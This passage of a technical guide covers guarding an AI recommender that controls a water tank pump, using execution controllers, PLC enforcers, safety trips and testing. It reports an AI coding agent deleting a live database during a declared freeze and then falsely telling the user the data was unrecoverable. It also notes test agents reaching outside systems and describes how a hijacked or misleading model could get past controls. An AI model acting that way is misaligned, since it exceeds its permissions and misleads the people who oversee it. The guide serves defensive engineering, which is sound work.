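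The recommender must have no way to write or approve rules. Bhattarai and Vu's theorem provides no guarantee if the model can choose what the checker denies. A sentence injected into the maintenance notes would then do permanent damage instead of affecting one proposal. Even an uncompromised model could gradually weaken the rules, since it would treat each refusal as an obstacle to the outcome it forecast. If engineers use a separate language model to draft a rule, the draft should have no effect until people have checked and signed it.

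### Enforcement at the PLC

A compromised PLC could run the pump regardless of what the execution controller decides. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Comprehensively Understanding the Run-time Security of Programmable Logic Controllers*, examined 23 PLCs from 13 leading vendors and found weak access control, fragile communication protocols, and control programs that could abuse the PLC's privileges. These weaknesses are a reason to put another check between the PLC's outputs and the equipment.

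*Runtime enforcement* means watching a program's actions as it runs and correcting the ones that break a rule. The enforcer can let an action through, suppress it, or insert one that is missing. *SoK* (2024), a review of PLC security, describes a more limited defence called ECFI, a monitor that detects when PLC software departs from its expected path but only alerts the operator.

Lanotte, Merro and Munteanu (2021), in *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers*, built enforcers that act without waiting for an operator. They simulated a water treatment plant with three tanks, each with its own PLC. Each PLC had a separate enforcer on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure for one task. They proved that an enforcer never alters behaviour that satisfies its rule (*transparency*) and never lets through behaviour that violates it (*soundness*).

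In the first attack, malware in one PLC waited 500 seconds and then blocked the commands to close a valve. The PLC's enforcer kept the inlet pumps off when the first tank was full, but had no rule about the valve, so water kept flowing into the second tank until it overflowed. Soundness still held, because nothing had broken the pump rule. Lanotte and colleagues then required the PLC to obey every request to close the valve within the same scan cycle, the short loop in which a PLC reads its sensors and sets its outputs. With this requirement, the enforcer inserted the missing command and the overflow stopped.

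In the second attack, malware in another PLC subtracted 30 from the water level it had read, so that PLC never requested the closure. The stronger valve rule couldn't help without a request. An enforcer on the second PLC did help, because it had the original sensor reading and inserted the request itself. Lanotte and colleagues didn't consider attacks that alter the reading in the sensor or on the network. They acknowledge that noisy measurements could make an enforcer correct a healthy PLC.

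Nobody can reconfigure these enforcers while they are running. Lanotte and colleagues argue that a rule based on the physics of the plant doesn't need to change when the PLC's program does. The tank's depth and floor area, for example, stay the same through many software updates. Because of the restriction, correcting an enforcer requires planned downtime.

A later paper, *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2026), adds a prediction of what will happen between checks. It describes the process with equations for continuous change, then calculates when the process would break a rule. In the paper's example, a faulty cruise controller would bring a car within 10 metres of the one in front. The enforcer delays one acceleration command, suppresses another, and inserts a command to slow down at 10.67 seconds, between the controller's regular one-second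 steps. With checks every 10 seconds at the tank, acting between them would save at most 1 cm of water, so the method is more valuable for faster equipment.

### The safety trip

The last layer, a safety instrumented system, should work even if the recommender, the execution controller and the PLC all fail. For the tank, it can be a float switch and a relay. When the water reaches 3.92 m, it lifts the float and the relay cuts the pump's power. If the pump takes the same 60 seconds to stop, the level reaches at most 3.98 m. An operator must go to the tank to reset the relay. With the longest delays, the relay may trip while the execution controller is already stopping the pump, which causes an unnecessary visit but no damage.

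IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511 applies its approach to process plants. Engineers first determine how much risk remains without the safety system, then how reliable the system has to be, which they state as a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. For systems that have to act no more than once a year, SIL 1 covers failure probabilities from 1 in 10 down to 1 in 100, and each higher level is ten times stricter.

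That probability depends heavily on how often the plant tests the trip. Suppose a float switch sticks once in 50 years on average, and nobody notices until the next test. With yearly tests, a stuck switch stays undetected for half a year on average, so the trip is out of action for 0.02 × 0.5 = 1 percent of the time and fails on about 1 demand in 100. If the plant tested it only every five years, the trip would fail on about 1 in 20.

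IEC 61511 also lets engineers claim at most a tenfold reduction in risk from an ordinary control system that doesn't meet the standard. A supplier's claim that its execution controller stops 99 percent of unsafe commands therefore isn't enough for a safety calculation.

IEC 62443, like CISA, calls for separating safety equipment from ordinary control equipment, so the trip should be in its own zone, with a conduit that carries only an outgoing signal showing whether the trip has acted. A trip built from a float and a relay needs no incoming connection. A plant with a programmable safety controller must also protect the engineering laptop, because malware on it could change the trip's settings. CISA notes that shutting the process down can limit the damage to financial loss if a safety network is compromised.

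### When two layers fail together

To calculate how often the tank would overflow, suppose a cautious engineer allows for 50 unsafe proposals a year, five times the number assumed so far. The execution controller misses 1 in 100, and the separate trip fails 1 time in 100. If these failures are independent:

50 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.005 overflows a year, or one in 200 years

Now suppose the trip reads the same level sensor as the controller, and a fault in that sensor causes 10 percent of the controller's misses. The trip is blind in all of those cases and fails in 1 percent of the rest:

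50 × 0.01 × (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.01) = 0.0545 overflows a year, or one in 18 years

| Controller misses that also blind the trip | Failure rate of the trip otherwise | Overflows a year | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100 | 0.005 | 200 years |
| 1% | 1 in 100 | 0.010 | 100 years |
| 10% | 1 in 100 | 0.055 | 18 years |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.050 | 20 years |

Making the trip ten times more reliable extends the interval between overflows by less than two years, because shared faults cause most of them. Better admission rules wouldn't prevent those overflows either. The most useful improvement is a second sensor, preferably one that works on a different principle, such as a float beside a pressure gauge.

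Even this calculation underestimates the risk from a shared sensor. It counts only overflows that begin with an unsafe proposal, but a sensor stuck at 2.50 m would also give the fallback controller a false reading, and that controller could then overfill the tank by itself. The faults also cluster, because every unsafe proposal gets through until someone repairs the sensor.

Two sensors can still share a weakness. They may come from the same supplier and contain the same software fault, or a technician may calibrate both against the same wrong reference. If the execution controller and a programmable trip use the same code to convert a signal into metres, one bug can disable both. The *beta factor* is the share of failures that affect redundant equipment together. IEC 61508 includes a scoring method that gives a beta factor of about 1 to 10 percent for sensors, depending on how well the designers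 have separated them. At the tank, the designers should trace both protective layers back to their power supplies, parts, software and maintenance staff to find anything they share.

These calculations don't apply to deliberate attacks. An attacker who finds the one unsafe command in 100 that gets through the controller can send it every time. Fifty attempts would then produce 50 misses, instead of the 0.5 expected from random faults. The attacker can also disable the trip first and wait for a night when the tank is nearly full. In 2017, attackers reached a safety controller at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, so a separate safety layer is a realistic target.

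IEC 62443 therefore bases its security levels on the attacker's skill, resources and motivation, and doesn't assign them failure probabilities. The designers should ask what each kind of attacker could reach. If one maintenance laptop can change both the admission rules and the trip's settings, whoever controls the laptop can defeat both layers, even if the product of their failure rates is tiny. An attacker on the network can't change a float switch wired to a relay, but someone standing at the tank can tie the float down, so the hatch needs a lock.

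## How a weak controller lets harm through

An execution controller can have signed rules, a verified kernel and a separate trip behind it and still allow harm. Seven weaknesses deserve attention, and each leaves signs an engineer can look for.

| Weakness | What an engineer might see at the tank |
|---|---|
| A second path to the equipment | The pump's flow changes with no matching entry in the controller's log |
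| Commands that are too broad | Several settings change after a single admitted command |
| Authority lent to the wrong request | An action appears under the controller's name, with no record of who asked for it |
| False or single-source sensor data | Two gauges disagree, or the level stays flat while the pump fills the tank |
| Permitted steps that add up | The flow climbs in small approved steps for an hour or more |
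| A compromised controller | The log shows 60 m³/h and the flow meter shows 180 |
| A controller that operators bypass | Refusals stop suddenly and the bypass switch stays on |

These signs help only if something records them. CISA notes that logging on OT equipment is often minimal, so the builder may have to add a recorder that copies every message to the PLC and every reading from the flow meter. Neither the recommender nor the execution controller should be able to write to the recorder.

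### A second path

In July 2025, an AI coding agent deleted a company's live database because it had direct access. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs code. According to SaaStr, the test and live versions shared one database, which Lemkin had not realised. He had declared a freeze on changes and repeated it eleven times in capital letters, but the agent still deleted the records of 1,206 executives and almost as many companies.

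Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it "should never be possible". The freeze existed only as text in the agent's input, and no software enforced it. The database accepted the agent's commands because the agent had valid access.

The Replit case shows how little an instruction can do to restrain a model that has access it should not have. It doesn't show a controller failing, because Replit had no execution controller for the agent to get around. The damage was also reversible, since Lemkin recovered his data, but a waterworks could not reverse a flood. The agent said it had "panicked" when its queries came back empty, which is poor evidence of the cause because a model generates such explanations in the same way as its other text.

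Replit has since separated the test and production databases. According to its documentation, the agent can't modify the production database, which holds the live data, and reads it only through a copy. The agent can still affect the live data indirectly, because when a user publishes a new version of the app, Replit makes the same structural changes to the production database that the agent made to the test one, including deleting tables. Replit first flags changes that could remove data, lets the user try them on a copy, and waits for approval, so the protection depends on how carefully the user reads the request. This protection covers only the database that Replit manages. If an app uses another database whose password the user has stored in the app's settings, the user has to check separately what the agent could do there.

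At the tank, a forgotten PLC password would be a similar weakness. The main defences are the list of paths and the connection tests from the model's host, but these tests can't find a path that doesn't use the network. CISA warns about USB drives and other removable media, which people use to carry files into isolated plants. If a technician copies a settings file from the model's host onto a USB drive and loads it into the PLC, the model's output reaches the PLC without going through any of the controller's rules.

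Even organisations with a lot of security expertise make such mistakes. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that AI agents being tested had reached other organisations' systems through gaps in the tests' isolation.

### Commands that are too broad

A command is too broad if the controller can't determine the command's effects from its name and parameters. Prisma, which makes database software for programmers, says that older versions of its tool suggested a reset command whenever the database got into a state the tool couldn't manage. Developers, and later their AI agents, followed the suggestion and deleted their databases. Other commands update a database to match the description in a program's code and delete any data that no longer fits.

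Such a command is useful on a test database and destructive on a live one, so a rule that allows it by name will wrongly allow it on the live one. Replit's publishing step has a similar risk. If a user renames a column and doesn't confirm that the change is a rename, the column's data is lost.

Suppose the tank's engineers let the recommender clear faults on the pump's electronic drive with a reset command that also restores the factory settings. The pump would restart at full speed, but the controller's log would show only one harmless-looking command. The engineers should look up every effect of a command in the manual before adding it to the list, and have the controller read back the drive's settings after the command runs. The recommender can use a command that only clears the fault, if the drive has one. Otherwise, only the operators should reset the drive.

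### Lending authority to the wrong request

A controller can also misuse its own permissions on someone else's behalf. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics in a system directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write there. The same directory contained the billing records. One customer named the billing file to receive the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write to that directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

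The customer had no right to change the billing file, but the compiler did. The compiler had authority from both the customer and its own licence, and could not specify to the operating system which one it was using. Hardy calls such a program a confused deputy. The code that wrote the output had been correct until Tymshare gave the compiler the extra permission. Blocking the billing file's name would not have been a lasting fix, because the directory held other sensitive files. Tymshare then let programs choose between their two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two.

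The tank's execution controller has more authority than the recommender, so it could become a confused deputy too. Suppose the controller lets the recommender request a report of its refused commands and choose the file where the report is saved. A hijacked recommender could choose the file that contains the admission rules. The controller's account might be able to write to that file even though the recommender's account can't, and the report would then damage the rules. If the controller requires signatures, it would reject the damaged file the next time it loaded the rules, but the plant would still have lost them.

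A weak rule can have the same effect without any files. Suppose the controller accepts the draining command whenever an operator has opened a maintenance period, without checking who sent the command. The recommender could then drain the tank during work on the pump, using permission the operator had given to someone else.

The controller should therefore judge each request by the requester's authority, and log the requester and the permission used. It should also choose file names and addresses itself. Hardy's own remedy is to use capabilities, as seL4 does. The customer would have given the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name. The customer couldn't have given it one for the billing file without already having access to that file.

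*Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a blog post by the security company Semgrep, predicts that AI agents will create confused deputies at "superhuman rates" and recommends capabilities as the answer. This is a vendor's forecast, but prompt injection does fit Hardy's description of a confused deputy. An agent that reads a hostile document may use its user's permissions to follow an outsider's instructions. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk formally define when a program is free from such attacks and relate this to information-flow integrity, which concerns whether untrusted data can influence trusted results. Capabilities reduce what a hijacked recommender can reach, but they don't check the choices it makes within that reach.

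### False or single-source sensor data

Even a correct rule gives the wrong result if the measurement it uses is wrong. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes show how serious this can be. Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157. Both aircraft had the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), conventional software that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface at the tail. MCAS acted when the measured angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was too high.

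Each aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. According to the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), false data from a single sensor activated MCAS. Indonesian investigators found that an earlier repair had left the Lion Air sensor miscalibrated and that nobody had noticed.

Boeing had already built a version of MCAS with more safeguards for the US Air Force's KC-46 tanker. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*, that version uses at least two sensors, moves the stabiliser only once per activation, and has limited power to push the nose down. In December 2015, a Boeing employee authorised to do certification work on the FAA's behalf asked whether a single sensor failure could affect the MAX version, but Boeing still put the single-sensor design into service.

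The same kind of error could easily happen at the tank. Suppose a technician replaces the level sensor and the new one reads 0.50 m too low. When the water is at 3.80 m, the controller reads 3.30 m, predicts 3.60 m and allows full flow. The tank overflows 200 seconds later. The controller's log would show no error, since the rule and the arithmetic were both correct.

A second gauge would reveal the error. If each gauge is accurate to within 2 cm, a difference of more than 4 cm means that at least one is faulty, but doesn't show which. Until a technician measures the depth by hand, the controller can use the higher reading for the overflow rule and the lower reading for the rule against running dry. If the readings are so far apart that the two rules conflict, the controller should call the operator.

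Boeing's revised software uses both sensors to keep a single faulty one from activating MCAS. The FAA also required airlines to test the sensors on every MAX before returning it to service, using a fixture that holds each sensor's vane in a known position. The tank's technician can similarly test a new sensor by comparing its reading with the measured depth at two levels. A test at one level would reveal a constant error but could miss a wrong scale.

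Unlike the tank, MCAS had no separate controller to check its commands before they moved the stabiliser, so the pilots were the only check. In this respect it resembled a model with direct control. But it failed because of a bad measurement, and an execution controller or fallback controller that relies on a single sensor would have the same weakness.

### Permitted steps that add up

A limit on the size of each command doesn't limit where a series of commands can end. Suppose the tank's engineers tighten the rate rule so that each command may change the flow by no more than 5 percent of the pump's range:

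0.05 × 180 m³/h = 9 m³/h

The pump is off, the level is 1.00 m and nobody is drawing water. Every five minutes, the recommender proposes another 9 m³/h. Reaching the full flow of 180 m³/h takes 180 / 9 = 20 commands, or 20 × 5 = 100 minutes.

| Command | Minute | New flow | Level at that moment | Forecast five minutes ahead | Rate rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 9 m³/h | 1.00 m | 1.02 m | Pass |
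| 5 | 25 | 45 m³/h | 1.15 m | 1.23 m | Pass |
| 10 | 50 | 90 m³/h | 1.68 m | 1.83 m | Pass |
| 15 | 75 | 135 m³/h | 2.58 m | 2.80 m | Pass |
| 19 | 95 | 171 m³/h | 3.57 m | 3.85 m | Pass |
| 20 | 100 | 180 m³/h | 3.85 m | 4.15 m | Pass |

The rate rule allows all 20 steps. If it were the only rule, the tank would overflow 150 seconds after the last step. The forecast rule would block the twentieth step, but the pump would already be running at 171 m³/h. At that flow the tank would overflow in less than three minutes, so the fallback controller would still have to stop the pump.

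Smaller steps only delay the problem. With a limit of 1 percent, the same climb takes 100 commands and a little over eight hours. A limit of 60 m³/h in any hour would still allow full flow after three hours. These rules only control how fast the flow changes, so the engineers also need a rule about the result, such as the forecast or a cumulative limit. Each such rule covers only the harm it describes. If an old inlet pipe started to leak at flows above 150 m³/h, the controller could approve every step until someone wrote a rule for the pipe.

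Each log entry looks harmless by itself, so an engineer looking for this weakness should plot the flow over several hours. The plot would show the flow rising in steps. Steadily growing demand on an ordinary morning can produce the same pattern, so the engineer also has to compare the flow with the water leaving the tank.

MCAS had the same weakness. According to the FAA, each command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount regardless of its current position. Pilots could counter it with an electric switch, but releasing the switch reset MCAS, which pushed the nose down again five seconds later if the false reading continued. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure counted more than 20 activations on the Lion Air flight and four on the Ethiopian flight. In June 2016, a Boeing engineer had written that a pilot could fight MCAS "and over time find themselves in a large mistrim",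 meaning with the stabiliser far from the position that balances the aircraft, but he did not think it was a safety issue.

Boeing's corrections limit both repeated activations and their total effect. MCAS can now act only once each time the sensors detect a high angle of attack, and it must stop while the pilots still have enough control to raise the nose. The second restriction concerns the result, as the tank's forecast does.

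Boeing also made each activation more powerful during development. The House committee found that Boeing originally limited MCAS to 0.6 degrees of stabiliser movement per activation, then raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, more than four times the original, in March 2016 and let MCAS act at lower speeds.

The safety analysis did not keep up. Bellamy (2019), summarising the Indonesian investigators' final report, writes that Boeing rated unintended activation a "major" hazard, which ruled out further analysis of how the system might fail. AirlineRatings adds that, because of this rating, Boeing did not test the full 2.5 degrees in a simulator or examine repeated false activations.

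Accounts differ on what the FAA knew. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020), the inspector general found that Boeing did not submit documents to the FAA detailing the increase in power. Boeing told the House committee that it had shared the wider operating range with the FAA many times and that FAA staff had observed it in test flights. Both accounts could be true if the information reached some FAA staff but not those responsible for judging the risk.

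A small change to a limit can undermine a safety analysis at the tank too. If engineers raise the permitted step from 9 to 60 m³/h, the recommender can reach full flow with three commands in 15 minutes, instead of 20 commands in 100 minutes. An analysis that assumed an operator would notice the increase within an hour would no longer be valid. The change should therefore trigger a new hazard analysis as well as new signatures on the rules.

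### A compromised controller

In 2017, attackers reached the safety equipment of a Saudi petrochemical plant and used malware known as Triton, Trisis or HatMan. OT Security Notes (2026), a set of teaching notes, calls it the first known malware designed to attack safety systems. CISA's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2017) explains that the malware altered the software of Triconex safety controllers so that an attacker could change their memory and run other code on them.

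According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)*, the attackers reached the safety equipment by moving through the office and plant networks. The US government attributes the malware to a Russian state research institution. *TRISIS Malware* (2017), a report by the industrial security company Dragos, found that the malware used no inherent vulnerability in the manufacturer's products. A reputable controller is therefore not enough, because its protection also depends on its connections and settings.

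One of those settings was a key switch. Kovacs reported in the trade publication SecurityWeek that the malware could deliver its payload only if the switch was in "Program" mode, which engineers use to change the controller's logic. The manufacturer advised customers not to leave the switch in that mode. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends showing an alarm on the operators' screens whenever the controller is in that mode, locking the key away, and cleaning laptops from other networks before they connect to the safety network.

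The attack ended with the safety system shutting down the process, which exposed the intrusion. The plant escaped physical damage, but US government analysts quoted by SecurityWeek warned that people, property or the environment could be harmed if the control and safety systems were degraded at the same time. The FBI expects attackers to keep targeting safety systems, whoever makes them.

Triton involved no AI model, and it targeted the last layer of protection. An execution controller acts earlier, so if someone took it over, the tank would still have its float switch. But an altered execution controller might not shut anything down. It could keep running normally and let through one command it should have refused when the tank was nearly full.

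Its own log would then be worthless as evidence, because whoever controls the software can also write false entries. A separate computer can reapply the admission rules to the independent recorder's data. If the PLC received a command for 180 m³/h when the level was 3.80 m, either the controller failed or the command came by another path. CISA warns that intruders often use tools already on a system, which makes them hard for ordinary security software to detect. Checking the commands avoids this difficulty because it doesn't depend on how the intruder got in. The checking computer needs only a one-way feed from the recorder and no connection to the PLC.

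### A controller that operators bypass

A controller can also become ineffective by refusing too much. The tank's model makes about 105,000 proposals a year, of which ten are assumed to be bad. If the rules stop all ten but also refuse 1 percent of the good ones, they make about 1,050 mistaken refusals a year, or about three a day, and fewer than one refusal in 100 prevents any harm. Operators who investigate a few refusals will reasonably conclude that the controller is a nuisance. If it has a bypass switch, someone may turn it on before a busy weekend and forget about it, which would let 576 proposals reach the pump unchecked in two days.

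CISA says that overly restrictive access controls must not put safety, performance or reliability at risk. It advises organisations to decide in advance how much risk they will accept, whom staff should call when a security control interferes with operations, and how to handle exceptions. An operator who needs a higher flow at three in the morning can then follow that procedure instead of using the switch.

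At the tank, the switch should transfer control of the pump from the recommender to an operator or the fallback controller. It should never connect the recommender directly to the PLC. It can expire at the end of the shift, show a permanent warning on the screen, and require a written reason. Engineers should read the refusals every week and correct the rules that cause most of the mistaken ones.

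The written reason for a bypass can matter more than the bypass itself. On the flight before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had the same fault. According to the House committee, a third pilot in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to use two switches that cut electrical power to the stabiliser's motor. This was the right decision, and the aircraft landed safely. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but not the use of the switches, and the next crew took off without information that could have helped them identify the fault. A bypass at the tank may also be the first evidence of a bad sensor, so the next shift needs to know about it.

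### Harm that no command check can see

The execution controller checks commands, but the model can also affect the plant by influencing people. After the Replit agent deleted the database, it told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. This was false, and SaaStr says it nearly prevented the recovery. A check on database commands would not have caught the statement.

Misleading advice could do more damage at the tank than a bad flow setting. The recommender might falsely report that the float switch is faulty and safe to disconnect, or that the reserve supply is ready, and the operator has the authority to act on either claim. SaaStr recommends that companies verify an AI's claims about recovery and keep documentation that doesn't depend on its knowledge. At a waterworks, this could mean printed instructions for restoring the pump's settings and a rule that nobody disables safety equipment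 on the model's advice alone. Restricting the recommender's messages to a few fixed types, such as a demand forecast or a maintenance date, would also give it fewer ways to persuade operators.

Poor decisions can also pass every rule. A recommender that saves electricity by letting the tank fall to 1.00 m every morning may never break a limit. But the tank then holds only 50 m³, which lasts half an hour if the pump fails while the town is drawing 100 m³/h. The fallback controller would have started the pump at 2.00 m, when the tank still held an hour's supply. A recommender that keeps the tank almost full may leave water standing so long that its disinfectant weakens.

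Some poor decisions only cost money. Suppose the pump uses 30 kW at full flow, and the model runs it for four hours a day when electricity costs €0.15 more per kilowatt-hour than at night. The controller refuses none of these commands, and the waste is 30 × 4 × 0.15 = €18 a day, or about €6,600 a year.

An engineer could write rules against some of these decisions, for example by setting a higher minimum level in the morning. Writing a rule for every preference would be a mistake, because each extra rule adds mistaken refusals and makes the controller harder to verify. A better way to find poor decisions is to calculate each month what the fallback controller would have done with the same demand, then compare the electricity cost, the number of motor starts and the lowest level. If the fallback controller would have done better on all three, the plant gains nothing from letting the model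 run the pump.

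## Testing the system before and after it goes live

Engineers can check for all seven weaknesses before the recommender controls a real pump. Zheng and colleagues point out that a model's strong benchmark results don't show that the system around it behaves correctly. The tests therefore have to cover the execution controller, PLC, sensors and fallback controller working together.

### Eight tests in order

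The order of the tests matters because an early failure makes later results meaningless. If the recommender can reach the PLC directly, it makes no difference how well the controller checks commands.

| Test | What the tester does at the tank | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Connections around the controller | Tries every listed path from the recommender's host | No attempt reaches the PLC, and the independent recorder shows no message from that host |
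| 2. Malformed and replayed commands | Sends duplicate fields, impossible flows and old sequence numbers, before and after a restart | The controller refuses and logs every one, then accepts the next valid command |
| 3. One command in two states | Proposes 180 m³/h at 3.69 m and at 3.71 m, with the pump already at 120 m³/h | The controller admits the first and refuses the second |
| 4. Bad sensor readings | Delays the readings beyond 30 seconds, disconnects both gauges, then sets them 10 cm apart | The controller refuses commands without a fresh reading, and calls the operator when the gauges disagree |
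| 5. Long permitted sequences | Runs thousands of simulated days of commands that each pass the rules | The level, daily volume and number of motor starts stay within their limits |
| 6. Loss of a component | Cuts off the recommender, the network and the controller in turn, at full flow in a nearly full tank | The fallback controller takes over and the level stays below 4.00 m without help from the float switch |
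| 7. Timing under load | Floods the controller with messages while it copies its log | The slowest check finishes within 10 seconds |
| 8. Handover | Triggers the fallback controller at full flow, then lets the recommender recover | The level peaks below 4.00 m, and control returns only under the agreed conditions |

The third test marks the two verdicts as one item, as Taukoor and colleagues did in their experiment, so the controller must get both right. Otherwise, a controller that refuses everything would earn half marks.

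The hardest sensor fault to detect is a gauge that puts a new timestamp on an old value. The reading passes the age check, so the controller can detect the fault only by comparing the two gauges. With the pump at full flow and nobody drawing water, the true level moves 4 cm away from the frozen value in 40 seconds, which is enough for the controller to detect. If the town draws exactly what the pump delivers, the level doesn't move and the gauges agree, so the tester has to run this test while the tank is filling or emptying.

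The sixth test can expose a delay the designers forgot. The switching point of 3.90 m allowed 100 seconds for an old reading, the wait between checks and the pump's stopping time. If the controller crashes just before a check, the PLC also waits for a time-out before starting the fallback controller. A 20-second time-out lets the water rise another 2 cm, so the designers would have to lower the switching point to 3.88 m. In service the float switch should still stop the pump in time, so the testers disconnect it on the bench.

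For timing, the slowest check matters more than the average. If one check in 10,000 took a minute, it would add only 6 milliseconds to the average, but the level could rise by 6 cm during that minute.

### From simulation to the live plant

CISA and its partners advise owners to test first on infrastructure built for testing, where crude models let them repeat tests quickly. The next tests use more realistic equipment, still separate from production, and tests on the live plant come last.

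In a simulation, software replaces the tank, the pump and the sensors. A simulated day of 288 commands can run in a second or less, so simulation suits the long sequences in test five. But it can't reveal anything its builders left out, such as a worn pump that takes 90 seconds to stop.

*Hardware-in-the-loop testing* connects the real execution controller and a real PLC to a simulated tank. A computer reads the PLC's electrical output to the pump, calculates the new water level, and sends back the signal that a gauge would produce. Testers can overflow the simulated tank repeatedly without spilling water. They can also find faults that pure simulation misses. For example, a PLC might treat the signal from a gauge with a 5-metre range as if the range were 4 metres, and so read 3.04 m when the water is at 3.80 m.

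The handover also needs a demonstration at the real tank, because the pump's stopping time can only be measured there. The engineers can lower every threshold by one metre, including those of the fallback controller, and check that the water stays below 3.00 m. Nothing floods if the test fails, and because the tank's walls are straight, the result also applies to the normal thresholds. Afterwards someone has to confirm that the normal thresholds have been restored.

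Next, the recommender proposes flows but nothing carries them out. The plant's existing controls run the pump, and the execution controller logs what it would have decided. Over four weeks, the recommender makes 8,064 proposals based on real demand and real operators' notes. The trial gives a good estimate of how often the controller would refuse, and engineers can examine each refusal without pressure to get the pump running again.

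The trial gives a much poorer estimate of how often the controller would admit something dangerous. Suppose the fallback controller runs the tank during the trial and stops the pump at 3.00 m. The level may rise another 6 cm while the pump stops, so it never goes above 3.06 m. Five minutes at full flow from there would raise it to 3.36 m at most. No flow the recommender proposes could cause an overflow, so a month without a dangerous admission is no evidence that the overflow rule works. The engineers can test the rule by replaying the trial's logged proposals on the bench with the tank almost full.

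Four weeks may also be too short to find out how bad the recommender's proposals can get. If one proposal in ten thousand is bad, there is a 45 percent chance that the trial contains no bad ones.

### Wrong admissions and wrong refusals

A *wrong admission* occurs when the controller allows a command that would break a safety limit given the actual state of the equipment. A *wrong refusal* occurs when it blocks a command that would not have broken any limit. Testers need to check the controller's verdicts against something other than the admission rules, such as the level that the simulated tank reaches five minutes later, because a check based on the same rules would repeat any mistake in them.

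Overall accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, does not show the rate of either error. The following comparison uses the cautious assumption from the earlier overflow calculation that 50 of the 105,120 proposals in a year are unsafe.

| | Controller that admits everything | Controller that stops all unsafe commands and 1% of safe ones |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong admissions | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
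| Wrong refusals | 0 of 105,070 | 1,051 of 105,070 |
| Overall accuracy | 99.95% | 99.00% |

Because almost all proposed commands are safe, a controller that admits every command can score higher on overall accuracy than one that blocks unsafe commands but wrongly refuses a few safe ones. Testers should therefore report wrong admissions as a share of unsafe commands and wrong refusals as a share of safe ones.

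CISA and its partners also want owners to know how false alarms compare with the base rate of real ones. For the second controller, only 50 of 1,101 refusals are justified, or about 1 in 22. That may be acceptable at the tank, where a wrong refusal only leaves the fallback controller in charge for a while. It would be much less acceptable on a power grid if the grid needed the refused command to stay balanced.

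### What 3,000 tests can show

Suppose testers send 3,000 independent unsafe commands and the controller refuses them all. If its true rate of wrong admission is *p*, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 5 percent gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95 percent confidence:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.001, or 0.1 percent

With 50 unsafe proposals a year, the upper bound is 50 × 0.001 = 0.05 wrong admissions a year, or one in 20 years, without counting the float switch. The true figure could be far lower. Supporting the miss rate of 1 in 100 in the overflow calculation would take only 299 tests without an error, while supporting 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000. If each hardware-in-the-loop test runs for the full five minutes, 3,000 of them take 250 hours, or a little over ten days.

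The calculation holds only if the tests resemble the unsafe proposals the recommender will make in service. Sending 180 m³/h at 3.80 m three thousand times amounts to one test, because a deterministic controller gives the same result each time. If bad proposals mostly come during thunderstorms, when the gauges are noisy, tests with clean signals will make the controller look safer than it is. If the testers find a wrong admission, they need 3,000 new cases after the repair, because repeating the old ones would mainly show that the repair worked.

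Engineers can run all 72,581 combinations of flow and level through the forecast rule. They only need to sample what they can't list in full, such as the order of past commands, network delays and gauge noise.

### When someone searches for the failing case

The bound of 0.1 percent applies only to unsafe commands that arrive by chance. Suppose the parser has a bug that lets through one unsafe command in a million. The 3,000 random tests have a 99.7 percent chance of missing it. At 50 unsafe proposals a year, the controller would wrongly admit one about every 20,000 years. But an attacker with a copy of the controller's software can search for that command at leisure, no matter how many random tests the controller has passed.

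Adversarial testers carry out this search first. They should have the source code, the admission rules and full control of the recommender's host, because an intruder may have all three. In fuzzing, a program generates millions of slightly damaged messages and looks for any that the parser accepts or that crash it. Another program can search for the series of permitted commands that brings the water closest to the brim, keeping each change that raises the peak level. These methods find faults that random tests would almost certainly miss, but the controller may still have a fault even if they find nothing.

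A proof can cover every case, provided its assumptions hold. At the tank, a flow of *q* m³/h raises the level by at most *q*/600 metres in five minutes. The forecast rule admits *q* at level *L* only if

*L* + *q*/600 < 4.00

If the pump delivers no more than *q* and no other water enters, the tank can't overflow during those five minutes, whatever the values of *q* and *L*.

Checking the assumptions shows that the rule ignores the time the pump takes to slow down. Suppose the pump is running at 180 m³/h with the level at 3.87 m, and the recommender proposes 60 m³/h. The rule predicts 3.97 m and admits the command. But the pump may take a minute to slow down, and at full flow that minute adds 6 cm. The remaining four minutes add 8 cm, so the level would reach 4.01 m. The monitor at the switching point should stop the pump before then, but the engineers should still correct the forecast. Zheng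 and colleagues recommend combining testing and proof in this way, using formal constraints to choose tests and failed tests to correct the formal model.

### The safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. It starts with a claim that someone could disprove. For the tank, the claim could be "Nothing the recommender sends can make the tank overflow or run dry, as long as the assumptions listed here are true." The safety case then gives evidence for each part of the claim.

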